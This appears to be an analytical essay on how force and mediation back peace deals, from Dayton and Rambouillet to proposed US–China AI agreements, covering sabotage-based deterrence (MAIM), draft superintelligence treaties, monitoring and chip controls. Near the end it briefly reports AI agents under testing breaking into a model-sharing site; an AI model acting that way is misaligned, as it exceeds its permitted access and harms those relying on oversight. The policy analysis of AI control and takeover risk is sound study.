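By the summer of 1995 Bosnia's Serbs, Croats and Bosniaks (Bosnian Muslims) had been at war for three years. In July Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 men and boys at Srebrenica, a town the UN had declared a safe area. In August Richard Holbrooke, an assistant secretary of state, took charge of a new American attempt to mediate. His military adviser was Lieutenant General Wesley Clark, who directed strategic planning for the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

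NATO began bombing the Bosnian Serbs on 30 August, two days after a mortar shell killed 43 people near a Sarajevo market. That day Slobodan Milošević, the president of Serbia, showed Holbrooke a paper in which the Bosnian Serb leaders authorized Milošević to negotiate for them. This was a big concession because it bypassed the men most opposed to a deal. The bombing had only just started, so it can hardly have caused the concession, although the threat of it may have helped.

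On 14 September the Bosnian Serbs agreed to pull their heavy guns back from Sarajevo, on terms that Clark helped to draft, and NATO stopped bombing. Holbrooke wrote in *To End a War* (1998) that NATO had almost run out of approved targets. If the Serb leaders had known this, they might have held out longer.

The Serbs were also losing on the ground. Croatia's army had overrun the Serb-held Krajina region in a few days in early August, and perhaps 200,000 Serbs fled. Croatian and Bosnian government troops then advanced through western Bosnia, cutting the Serbs' share of the country from about 70 per cent to about half. The United States, Russia and three European powers had been offering them 49 per cent since 1994. The offensives moved the front close to the proposed division before delegates met to discuss it.

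The effect of the bombing is hard to separate from that of the offensives because they happened at the same time. Milošević also wanted an end to the sanctions that had damaged Serbia's economy. The bombing made refusing a deal more painful, but it couldn't have moved the front by itself. If Werner and Yuen are right about why ceasefires fail, the offensives may have done more to make the deal last, because they left the Serbs with little reason to think they could win back what they had lost.

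Holbrooke led the talks at an air base in Dayton, Ohio, from 1 to 21 November. Clark worked on the map and the treaty's military provisions. He helped settle the width of a land corridor to the Bosniak town of Goražde by showing Milošević the mountains on a Pentagon computer that simulated flying over them. Clark also had to satisfy his own institution, the Pentagon, which wanted its soldiers to do as little as possible in Bosnia, while Holbrooke wanted them to have wide powers. The final text authorised the commander to do many things that it didn't require.

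NATO then deployed about 60,000 soldiers, roughly a third of them American, to separate the armies. The two sides needed to trust each other less than in most civil war settlements, because the treaty let the Bosnian Serbs and the federation of Bosniaks and Croats keep separate armies, which they did for another ten years. A much smaller European force replaced NATO's in 2004.

Beardsley regards Dayton as a good use of leverage to stop a humanitarian disaster, but a poor model for building a self-sustaining peace. Bosnia's politicians have often threatened to break up the country, but large-scale fighting has not resumed, even though the foreign force at times shrank to fewer than a thousand soldiers. Either the terms had become tolerable or everyone expected the outsiders to return if a war began.

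### Rambouillet: the threat that failed

Holbrooke and Clark negotiated with Milošević again in October 1998, over Kosovo, a Serbian province where Serbian forces were fighting ethnic Albanian guerrillas. NATO threatened to bomb, and Milošević agreed to withdraw some forces and let in unarmed monitors. Clark, by then NATO's top commander, and a German general settled how many police would leave. NATO sent no one who could enforce the agreement on either side. The guerrillas moved into the abandoned positions, Serbian forces came back, and by January the agreement was falling apart.

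In February 1999 the United States, Russia and four European governments summoned both sides to Rambouillet, near Paris. Their plan would have given Kosovo wide self-government, withdrawn most Serbian forces and brought in a NATO force. A meeting after three years would have decided the province's final status. NATO again threatened to bomb Serbia. The Albanian delegation signed in March, after much hesitation. Serbia refused, and the bombing began on 24 March.

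The threat probably made the Albanians more willing to sign, because NATO could hardly bomb Serbia over a plan that both sides had rejected. The demand was much harder for Milošević to accept than the one at Dayton. He had given up land in Bosnia, but Kosovo was part of his own country and central to Serbian nationalism. Unlike in 1995, he did not see a war being lost on the ground, because his army was stronger than the guerrillas. He may also have expected the bombing to be short.

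He also had reason to fear a second demand. The reference to "the will of the people" in the clause on Kosovo's final status sounded to many Serbs like a promise of independence, and an appendix let NATO troops move freely through all of Yugoslavia, the federation of Serbia and Montenegro. The appendix probably didn't decide the outcome, since Serbia had objected to any NATO force in Kosovo before anyone made an issue of the appendix. But a mediator who wants to reassure a government about its sovereignty should presumably not ask it to let foreign troops move freely through its whole territory.

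Milošević gave in after 78 days. The June terms were in one way worse for Serbia than the document it had refused, because all its forces had to leave Kosovo. But they put the UN in charge of the province, dropped the three-year timetable and confined NATO troops to Kosovo. About 50,000 soldiers, most of them from NATO countries, then went in, and part of the force was still there 25 years later.

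### Whose warning will a government believe?

Viktor Chernomyrdin, Russia's envoy, was one of two men who brought the final terms to Belgrade. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, uses him to argue against the common view that a mediator should be neutral. Serbia could believe a Russian who warned that NATO was preparing to invade, because Russia would have preferred Serbia to keep Kosovo. Argentina's military ruler, Leopoldo Galtieri, did not believe a similar warning from the United States after his forces seized the Falkland Islands in 1982. An envoy of Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state, told him, correctly, that Britain would fight. Galtieri asked the envoy why he was telling him this and said the British wouldn't fight.

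Haig sympathised with Britain, so Galtieri had an obvious reason to doubt him. Kydd's model implies that a neutral mediator is also hard to believe, for a less obvious reason. Suppose B must decide whether to give up a province that A claims, and a mediator privately thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that A will fight for it. A neutral mediator cares only about avoiding war, so she will tell B that A is certain to fight, because if B then gives up the province, even the 10 per cent risk is gone. B knows she has this incentive, so it ignores her warning.

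Now suppose the mediator is B's friend. A war would cost her 10, and B's loss of the province would cost her 3. If B stands firm at a 10 per cent risk of war, she expects to lose only 1, so she tells B to keep the province. At 80 per cent she expects to lose 8, so she tells B to give it up. B can believe this advice because she would have told B to keep the province if the risk were low. But if she sympathised with B so much that the loss of the province cost her 9, she would tell B to stand firm even at 80 per cent, and B could not learn from her advice which risk it faced.

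The Kosovo example does not fit the model neatly. The other envoy in Belgrade, Ahtisaari, came from a country outside NATO and had no particular sympathy for Serbia. Kydd also notes a rival account in which Russia no longer shared Milošević's aims and the threat of invasion mattered little.

Neutrality may be more useful for other parts of a mediator's job. *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (Kydd, 2006) concludes that when two sides distrust each other, a mediator biased towards one side will be ineffective, and so will one who only wants them to cooperate. The mediator best placed to build trust has moderate views, cares about the issue and would not suffer too much from conflict.

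Isak Svensson's *Who Brings Which Peace?* (2009) examined civil wars between 1989 and 2004 and found that biased mediators were more likely than neutral ones to produce agreements with power-sharing and outside security guarantees. Svensson argues that neutral mediators want the war to end soon and may accept a poor agreement, while biased mediators try to protect the side they favor. But a government that favors one side may also have more money and soldiers to offer, and these, rather than its bias, may produce the better terms.

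A guarantor doesn't have to be neutral either. Walter points out that white Rhodesians thought Britain favoured them, which seems to have made them less afraid of handing over power. The rebels could accept this because British-led troops also stood between them and the Rhodesian army.

### Could anyone do this for the strongest states?

Force seems to have helped most when fighting had already brought the situation on the ground close to the proposed terms, or when outsiders stayed to protect a side that had weakened itself. Both conditions held at Dayton and neither did in Kosovo in the winter of 1998–99, where the threat of force produced a short-lived arrangement and then a refusal.

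An outside power can't easily guarantee an agreement between the United States and China. Walter says that a credible guarantor needs an interest in keeping its promise, enough military power to punish either side, and a way to show its resolve, such as stationing soldiers there. No third country is strong enough to punish either the United States or China, and both have nuclear weapons. A weaker country could still decide an evenly matched contest by joining the victim of a breach. But the states that could add the most strength, such as Japan, the larger European powers and Russia, already lean towards one side, so they could reassure at most one of the two.

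European governments tried something similar in 1925 with the Locarno treaties. Britain and Italy promised to help France, Belgium or Germany if one of the others attacked it, and to uphold the ban on German troops in the Rhineland. Hitler sent troops there in March 1936, and neither guarantor acted. Britain was probably strong enough to act with France, but it did not want a war over German soldiers on German land. Italy was invading Ethiopia and had fallen out with Britain over it.

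Strong states may also need a guarantor less than rebels do. They keep their armies when they sign a treaty, so they can usually survive being cheated. Outsiders without an army can still carry messages between them, suggest terms and help with verification. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, public appeals by U Thant, the acting UN secretary-general, gave Kennedy and Khrushchev a way to delay a confrontation at sea without appearing to give in to each other.

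## What would force behind an AI agreement do?

Without an outside guarantor, the United States and China would mostly have to enforce an AI agreement themselves. One published proposal relies on sabotage and needs no treaty, while others include military action in a treaty's terms. These proposals stem from a fear that AI could change the balance of power too quickly for ordinary bargaining. Fearon's commitment problem explains why such a fast change would be dangerous.

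### Why a state might attack before it falls behind

Take states A and B again, and suppose they have something worth 1 to divide today and something else worth 1 to divide tomorrow. A war today would settle both divisions and reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. A would win with probability 0.8, so fighting today is worth (0.8 × 2) − 0.1 = 1.5 to A.

But B is training an AI system that will make it much stronger, and A's chance of winning will drop to 0.4 by tomorrow. Fighting then would be worth only 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to A, so B has no reason to offer A more than that. Even if B gives up everything today, A gets at most 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 by waiting, so A attacks.

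Both sides could do better than war. War is worth only 0.3 to B, so B would agree to give A everything today and 0.6 tomorrow, leaving A with 1.6 and itself with 0.4. But tomorrow B could break its promise and offer A only 0.3, and A would have to take it.

A slower shift makes a deal possible. If A's chance of winning falls only to 0.7, fighting tomorrow is worth 0.6 and waiting can yield up to 1.6. An agreement that slowed B's training enough to keep A's chance above 0.6 would remove A's reason to attack, even if B kept building better systems.

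How long the advantage would last matters at least as much as how quickly it arrives. If A has only an even chance of winning today, it would get 0.9 by fighting, and B could always concede more than that today. But suppose tomorrow is worth 10, because whoever dominates then will dominate for decades. Fighting at even odds would now get A (0.5 × 11) − 0.1 = 5.4. If A's chance will fall to 0.1, it can get at most 1 + (0.1 × 10) − 0.1 = 1.9 by waiting, so it does better by fighting now. The less likely AI is to bring such lasting dominance, the less reason there is to think it would push states into war.

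The example also assumes that a war settles everything, but a strike on a data centre may only delay the other side. If A's attack won it only today's share, A would get 0.7 now and 0.3 tomorrow, for a total of 1.0, which is less than the 1.3 it might get by waiting.

Higher losses from war wouldn't necessarily deter an attack. If A's losses from fighting were 0.3, it would get 1.3 by attacking and at most 1.1 by waiting, because higher losses would also weaken its position tomorrow. Attacking stops being worthwhile only when the losses exceed 0.6. A nuclear war would cause far greater losses, which is a good reason to think neither Washington nor Beijing would start one over a training run. Sabotage is more tempting because the attacker would lose much less.

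Whether AI would shift power this far is also disputed. The usual worry is about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, notes that a government can keep its nuclear command system cut off from outside networks, so even a superintelligent attacker might leave it with dozens of usable warheads. A rival only a few months behind might also never fall much further behind. Delaney still thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence.

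### Sabotage in place of war

The best-known proposal accepts that states will want to stop a rival and tries to make them do it by less dangerous means. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that no great power would sit still while another used AI to gain control over it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They expect a threatened state to move up a series of steps:

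1. espionage, to learn what the rival is building;
2. covert sabotage, such as tampering with a training run so that the model turns out worse than it should;
3. open cyberattacks, for instance on a data centre's power supply or cooling;
4. physical attacks on data centres;
5. wider hostilities against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

If every state expects this, none should gain by racing ahead. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and say they are describing a likely state of affairs, not advocating attacks.

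The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM a state would act first to disable an AI project it feared, rather than strike back after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare it with the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They intend MAIM to hold only for some years, until governments can agree on something they can verify.

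In the numerical example, sabotage that kept A's chance at 0.7 would be better for A than war if it took less than 0.1 from A's payoff. The strongest argument for the scheme is that a government has less reason to start a war now if it believes it can sabotage a training run later.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, object that the threat might not deter anyone. A state would lose its AI programme whether it gave in or was attacked, so it may as well carry on and hope the attack never comes. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a rival determined to race. The rival would have to spend money protecting its data centres, and if the threats were aimed at the riskiest methods, it might choose slower ones.

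The reply seems right, but it means the scheme promises only to slow a rival, which is a smaller achievement than deterring it. Rehman and colleagues also overstate their case a little, because a country that stops voluntarily can still use its chips and engineers for permitted work, whereas a bombed country may lose both.

Delaney, who had criticised the scheme in an article with Peter Wildeford, later estimated how likely it is to work. He started with the 70 per cent chance that China would fear American superintelligence. He then gave a 60 per cent chance that China would carry out enough sabotage to delay American AI by six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent. The figures are one person's judgement, and the steps aren't independent, since China is more likely to act if it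 expects the Americans to give way. The estimate also counts a delay of only six months as success, although Delaney thinks the delay could be much longer.

### What the draft treaties allow

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation, wants a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence, which it thinks would probably kill everyone if built with anything like today's methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². It would also move all large groups of AI chips into inspected buildings and ban research that would make AI more capable.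 Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it doesn't exist.

A closely related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Most articles are nearly identical in the two texts, but this one gives different people the power to judge a breach.

| | Scher and colleagues | *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* |
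|---|---|---|
| Governing council | United States and China, with others possibly joining | Five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states |
| Ordering an inspection | By consensus | By majority |
| Finding a breach | By consensus | By majority |
| Who may use force | Any member state | Any member state |

Suppose American satellites detect unexplained heat from a warehouse in western China, and Washington raises it with Beijing. China must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and explain the heat within five days. If the explanation is poor, the United States can ask the council for an inspection, and once the council orders one, China has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. The council can then demand more monitoring, make China give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend what both drafts call Protective Actions, which include hacking, seizing chips and bombing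 AI hardware.

But in the version by Scher and colleagues, China sits on the council and must consent to its decisions, so it could block both the inspection and any finding against itself. The United States would then have to use a separate article that requires no vote. It lets any member take Protective Actions if it has "credible evidence" that someone is working towards superintelligence in breach of the rules, as long as the actions are necessary and proportionate. The member is supposed to try trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council first, but it may attack without trying any of these if it judges that there is an emergency.

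The attacker also has to publish a statement listing its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. It may publish this after the attack if secrecy requires, so the target has no guaranteed warning. The council reviews the attack afterwards, and here too the attacker could be one of the two states whose agreement the council needs.

The other draft has no veto, so eight of its fifteen council members could find the United States or China in breach, much as Baruch's plan would have let a majority punish the Soviet Union. It's hard to see either country agreeing to that. Great powers may never sign a treaty that denies them a veto, but if they have one, each will judge for itself whether the other is in breach.

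Scher and colleagues know that arms control treaties usually don't mention force. They mention it because they think the threat is central to the agreement, and because a written clause can also set limits, such as a ban on annexing territory or changing a government. This argument is reasonable if states would attack anyway. But the clause could make a doubtful attack look lawful, since the other members promise not to retaliate against any action that meets its terms.

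### Would anyone see a breach in time?

Force can only stop a forbidden project if somebody notices it before it finishes. Much of the disagreement is about how quickly a project could finish. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to threaten sabotage when a rival starts an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors without people. David Abecassis, one of the MIRI treaty's drafters, objected that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that most projections give months or years. Under the treaty's own timetable, a request for clarification and an inspection take about a week even if nobody obstructs them, which would be acceptable if the recursion took a year but useless if it took ten days.

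It may also be hard to say when a recursion has begun. If AI systems do nine-tenths of a company's research while people approve every experiment, the company hasn't crossed the line as Hendrycks and Khoja define it, but a rival might already be alarmed. Delaney expects that a state trying not to provoke others will enlarge its training runs gradually, so that rivals see no obvious moment to act.

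Hendrycks and Khoja think a vague red line can still deter. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is weak because everybody would notice a national blackout, whereas automation inside a laboratory is gradual and mostly invisible. It is also unclear whether the threat has protected the grid.

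Chips are easier to monitor than laboratories, and the MIRI drafts start with them. The drafts exempt groups of chips with no more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. A small hidden cluster could become more dangerous as methods improve. Running at full speed, sixteen H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third every year. After three years, the same chips could do the equivalent job in about 27 days. This is why the drafters want to restrict research as well, although they admit that a few researchers working with ordinary computers would be hard to catch.

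McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, doubt that monitoring could work. They argue that inspectors would need deep access to models, data and code, which governments and companies would refuse to give, and that countries break their promises when their security is at stake. The MIRI drafts, which came later, partly address this by relying on chip counts, whistleblowers and each country's own spies, but they would still require a good deal of access, including continuous checks on what the chips are doing. McBride and Thierer conclude that the United States should stay ahead instead of signing anything binding. That is B's strategy in the numerical example, and it works only if A cannot attack or has too much to lose by attacking.

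### Could an attacker reach the target?

A spy agency could probably damage a frontier training run today, and in several ways. Hendrycks and Khoja note that frontier training takes billions of dollars' worth of equipment, in buildings too large and too hot to hide underground easily. Most laboratories have poor security, and only a few suppliers make the best chips.

This would be less true of a state that had prepared for an attack. It could move its computers into hardened sites or spread one training run across many places, and improve its defences against hackers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, the scheme would depend on the threat of missiles and become dangerously unstable. Other states would have lost their milder options and would have to choose between doing nothing and committing an act of war.

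Hendrycks and Khoja would therefore discourage states from hardening their projects too much. According to Delaney, someone who shares their view would want data centres built in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and would not aim for the highest level of cybersecurity. Accepting weaker cybersecurity is a lot to ask, because if Chinese intelligence can sabotage a data centre, it can also steal the finished model, and criminals might get in by the same route.

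Some of the targets may also be in third countries. Before the American chip rule of November 2026, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. An American strike on a Chinese training run might therefore have meant bombing a data centre in a country such as Malaysia. Washington instead used the rule to restrict the rentals.

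The timing of a strike also matters, because a half-trained model exists in one place or a few, while anyone can copy a finished one onto ordinary storage and take it away. A strike a week after training ends could destroy the building but miss the model. Scher and colleagues want the limits to apply well before that point, partly because controls on running a dangerous model would be much more intrusive than controls on training it.

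### Threatening a nuclear power

Most of the precedents that Scher and colleagues give for Protective Actions were aimed at Iran or Iraq: sanctions, the Stuxnet computer virus that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the strikes on Iran in June 2025. Neither country had nuclear weapons. Their other example is North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then tested a bomb in 2006. Sanctions didn't stop its nuclear program.

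The Iranian precedent looks less encouraging after 2026, when more bombing didn't make Iran send its enriched uranium abroad. If bombing can't settle a dispute with a country that has no nuclear weapons, a threat against China's or America's data centres is even less likely to succeed.

Cyberattacks are the most credible part of the threat, because governments already carry them out against each other without going to war. Physical strikes would be new. Delaney notes that no two nuclear-armed rivals have fought a major war directly, and that China may hold back because it expects fierce retaliation on its own territory. The Americans might take a Chinese warning for a bluff, since Beijing has issued many "final" warnings and followed them with little action.

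Escalating gradually could help with this, because a state that has already cut a data centre's power for a day is easier to believe when it threatens something worse. But each small attack also reveals a weakness and gives the target time to fix it. If the attack is covert, the target may not recognise it as a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't require anyone to know who was responsible, because the risk of sabotage deters by itself. Even if that is true, a government that can't tell who spoiled its training run doesn't know whom to negotiate with, and it could blame the wrong country.

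Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is the real aggression and that sabotage would be self-defence. They expect governments to accept this view as they learn what superintelligence could do, much as governments came to accept nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right about the trend, but for now a president whose country's data centre has been sabotaged will probably see an attack on the country, whatever the attacker calls it. The promise in the MIRI drafts not to treat such strikes as provocation would therefore be hardest to keep just after a strike.

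### Would compliance end the threat?

The MIRI drafts include terms meant to assure a target that an attack will end if it complies. The attack must stop once inspectors certify that the forbidden work has ended, or once the target has surrendered or destroyed its chips. The attacking state can also end the attack by announcing that the danger has passed, and its own judgement is the only one it is sure to get.

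A state can't escape by leaving the treaty either. It must give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making machines. It can still be attacked afterwards. These terms are meant to stop one country outside the treaty from ruining it for everybody. A government that joins must therefore give up the means to build advanced AI more or less for good, and trust its rivals to do the same. If they cheat, it will face them in a weaker position, which is the same fear as the one about the hills above B's capital.

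Scher and colleagues mention an alternative to bombs, in which American and Chinese officials install switches inside each other's chip clusters that could permanently disable the chips. This penalty would kill nobody and could work within minutes. A government might be tempted to use its switches first in a crisis, although the other side could then use its own.

Without a treaty, assurance depends on what the leading state promises about the future. Delaney doubts that any promise the United States made before achieving dominance would bind it afterwards, when nobody could punish it for changing its mind. As a partial remedy, he suggests that the United States could train its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block attempts to build a system without that rule. Washington may not want to accept this constraint, and Beijing would need a way to verify that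 the systems had been trained this way.

China would also have to make concessions. If it sabotaged American projects while expanding its own, Americans would reasonably see a bid for dominance and fight back. Delaney thinks that if China were frightened enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on itself. If so, the deal would result in large part from fear of superintelligence, and only partly from the threat of force.

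### Chips and minerals, the pressure in use

The pressure Washington and Beijing put on each other over AI is economic. The chip rule that the US Commerce Department published three days before the Shenzhen summit requires American approval before data centres abroad supply substantial computing power to Chinese companies. It also requires export licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). Chinese companies can still rent computing power inside the United States, where Washington could presumably cut it off most easily.

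It isn't clear that anyone meant the rule as leverage in the AI talks. The Commerce Department said the rule was meant to stop companies from using rented computers to get around existing restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips*. The department was also under pressure at home over reports that it had ignored chip smuggling. But the same article notes that Trump often takes punitive measures on technology before he meets Xi. Washington doesn't seem to have named any concession on AI that China could make to get the rule lifted.

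The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips* reports that the Commerce Department said Scott Bessent's Treasury wrote the rule with the National Security Council. If so, Bessent is in an awkward position, because the department that leads the AI dialogue for the United States also helped write the measure that most angered the other side. However, Commerce had a reason to share the responsibility, because Bessent had just publicly criticised it for failing to blacklist a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China.

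China's leverage comes from minerals. It makes 99 per cent of the world's low-purity gallium and about 80 per cent of its natural graphite, and it leads in germanium production. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for chip controls, and a year later it suspended the ban as part of the trade truce. Since then, according to The Business Times, the two countries have had a tacit bargain in which Washington holds off on new technology restrictions and China keeps its minerals flowing. Each side says the other hasn't kept to it. American officials complain that shipments of rare earth magnets are too small and too slow.

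China's foreign ministry called the November rule economic coercion and said it went against what the two governments had agreed. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. But on 24 November, five days after the summit, China extended the suspension of its minerals ban until 27 January, The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports. A Chinese trade researcher quoted in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) presented this as goodwill. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, was more guarded in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). She said the extension was only for two months and a separate ban on sales to the American military remained in force. The day after China's announcement,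 Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods.

Neither government says that the chip rule damaged the AI talks. The Chinese account of the summit called the discussions positive and promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said that competition over AI had no bearing on the understanding about human involvement in military operations, The Straits Times reported, and he defended the tighter controls in the same interview. Both governments had reasons to play down the quarrel, because another meeting was possible in December and the truce was about to run out. The pressure evidently didn't stop the talks, but there is no sign that it won a concession on AI. Xi may have held something back because of the rule, but outsiders wouldn't know.

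A government can reverse export controls, so Washington could offer to license more chips if China accepted a limit on training, and withdraw the licences if China exceeded the limit. But the offer loses value as China learns to make its own chips. Shares in the Chinese chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 9 per cent the day after the rule came out. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong thinks Beijing wants to end its dependence on American technology within two or three years, while Bessent believes Chinese chips are probably many years behind.

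The controls also affect the commitment problem. Washington describes them as protecting its lead, which a Chinese planner could read as a plan to weaken China over time. That puts China in A's position in the numerical example. Controls that slow Chinese AI while American companies keep training larger models would increase the expected shift in power, unless they came with some limit on the American side.

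## Who should lead which part of the talks on frontier AI?

Writers on the US–China talks disagree about who should lead them, partly because they want the talks to achieve different things. The people who test models can run the meetings if the two governments only compare testing methods. But an agreement to limit training would need someone with the power to make companies, ministries and perhaps armies comply, which engineers don't have.

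### The candidates

Economic officials now lead the talks, and the best argument for them is their access to the president. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reports that Bessent pressed for tighter chip controls for months and got them a few hours before Trump's delegation left for Asia. A career diplomat could hardly have done that. But by mid-November Bessent's talks with He Lifeng had produced few tangible results, and his influence depends on one president's favour.

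*AI Dialogue with China*, a paper from the free-market Washington think tank R Street, objects to leaving AI talks to either diplomats or the Treasury. R Street argues that China sent diplomats instead of engineers and scientists to the Biden-era talks, which limited what anyone could discuss. In its view, the Treasury is suited to talks on tariffs and currencies but "has no business establishing technical norms around AI safety". It also warns that finance officials may pursue a signed document because it looks good at a summit. R Street wants the governments to talk without signing anything binding, so it doesn't have to say who could make them keep to a deal. If the goal is a binding deal, its objection applies mainly to a Treasury secretary negotiating without engineers.

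Foreign ministries have embassies, overnight staff and files from earlier talks. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh suggest that the State Department host the American end of an incident channel, because it already runs the American end of a similar centre for nuclear notifications.

The case for technical experts rests largely on what went wrong at the US-China talks in Geneva in 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that the discussion drifted into politics and trade because American technical experts faced Chinese diplomats. They want each side to pair senior officials with experts. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, gives a similar account and adds that the Chinese delegates wanted American export controls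 lifted.

But Asia Society thinks generalists ran the American side too. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China's science ministry, planning agency, internet regulator and industry ministry took part in support of the diplomats. China may therefore have had enough expertise but a different purpose, and more engineers would not have changed its instructions.

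Experts may also be too hopeful about what governments will agree to. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel asked seven former American officials with experience of US–China talks, and six people from unofficial dialogues on AI safety, to rate twelve possible topics. Both groups thought most of the topics were valuable, but the former officials saw a better than even chance of progress on only two, nuclear risk and using AI to fix flaws in open-source software. The unofficial group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. A survey of thirteen people, mostly Kimmel's own contacts, can't settle whether experts are too hopeful, but a delegation would probably benefit from including people from both groups.

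A leader could also send someone from his inner circle. MacCarthy and Schonander mention a rumour that Beijing was considering sending Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff and a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top body. Cai could have taken questions straight to Xi. They quote Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who thought this would help only if both sides also brought people who understood the technology.

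Published calls for the military to lead the talks as a whole seem to be rare. Two proposals would give it a more limited role. The website China-US Focus carried a suggestion that defence departments might join future talks. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, would adapt existing defence channels to handle military AI in the physical world.

A stronger case for a military lead could start with the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence service, which has AI expertise and far more influence in Washington than the civilian testers. But the NSA is a spy agency, and if it told Chinese officials which hacking skills it looks for in a model, it might reveal something it wants to keep secret.

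### The expertise-authority gap

Asia Society's Center for China Analysis calls the underlying problem the "expertise-authority gap". In both countries, the ability to test frontier models and the authority to act on the results mostly belong to different people.

The clearest American example is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small part of the Commerce Department. It has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of the government, but it relies on companies to give it access voluntarily and can't stop a release. It is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for the AI company Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations.

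An executive order that month asked developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to their most capable models before release. Asia Society describes the arrangement as voluntary, while the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says it is effectively a secret licensing system. If the think tank is right, the US government has more control over releases than it admits, but its negotiators would find it hard to offer Beijing a rule they can't disclose.

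China's foreign ministry speaks for China abroad, but Asia Society says it lacks the technical capacity, rank and budget to direct the agencies that matter at home. These include the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy and has a growing role in AI, and the People's Liberation Army. The army answers to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, and follows AI through the commission's science and technology arm. A Chinese diplomat who promised that a person would approve every drone strike would need Xi to order the army to comply.

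He Lifeng is better placed to lead on economic questions. Asia Society reports that he still has influence in the planning commission through officials in his network, although another vice-premier formally oversees the commission. That influence does not give him authority over the army, but it may be the best reason for China to keep an economic official in charge of any talks about data centres.

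### What should the companies do?

Nuclear weapons scientists worked for the governments that negotiated the treaties, or for laboratories they funded. Most of the people who understand frontier models work in small teams at private companies, which own the models and compete with one another.

Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed a regular working group of officials, scientists, AI companies and independent safety groups from both countries. The group would discuss "pacing", or deliberately slowing AI development so that methods of controlling it can catch up. The think tank also wanted American officials to open the talks with a technical briefing on a July incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI's engineers could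 probably have answered questions from the Chinese side better than any official.

Such a mixed group seems better suited to exploring an idea than to committing a government. A company may prefer a definition of "incident" that leaves out its own near misses, or a safety test that its models already pass. Singer wants the American government to work closely with developers, partly so that officials don't reveal trade secrets by accident, but to stay aware that the companies have their own interests. Kimmel similarly wants governments to use outside expertise but make the decisions themselves. As a precaution, governments could show a draft separately to engineers at several rival companies, since each would have a reason to point out wording that favoured another.

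The mere presence of companies could also cause trouble. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking capabilities, and Chinese state television attacked the company shortly before the September talks. Anthropic's engineers might be more useful in a nearby room, answering the American delegation's questions.

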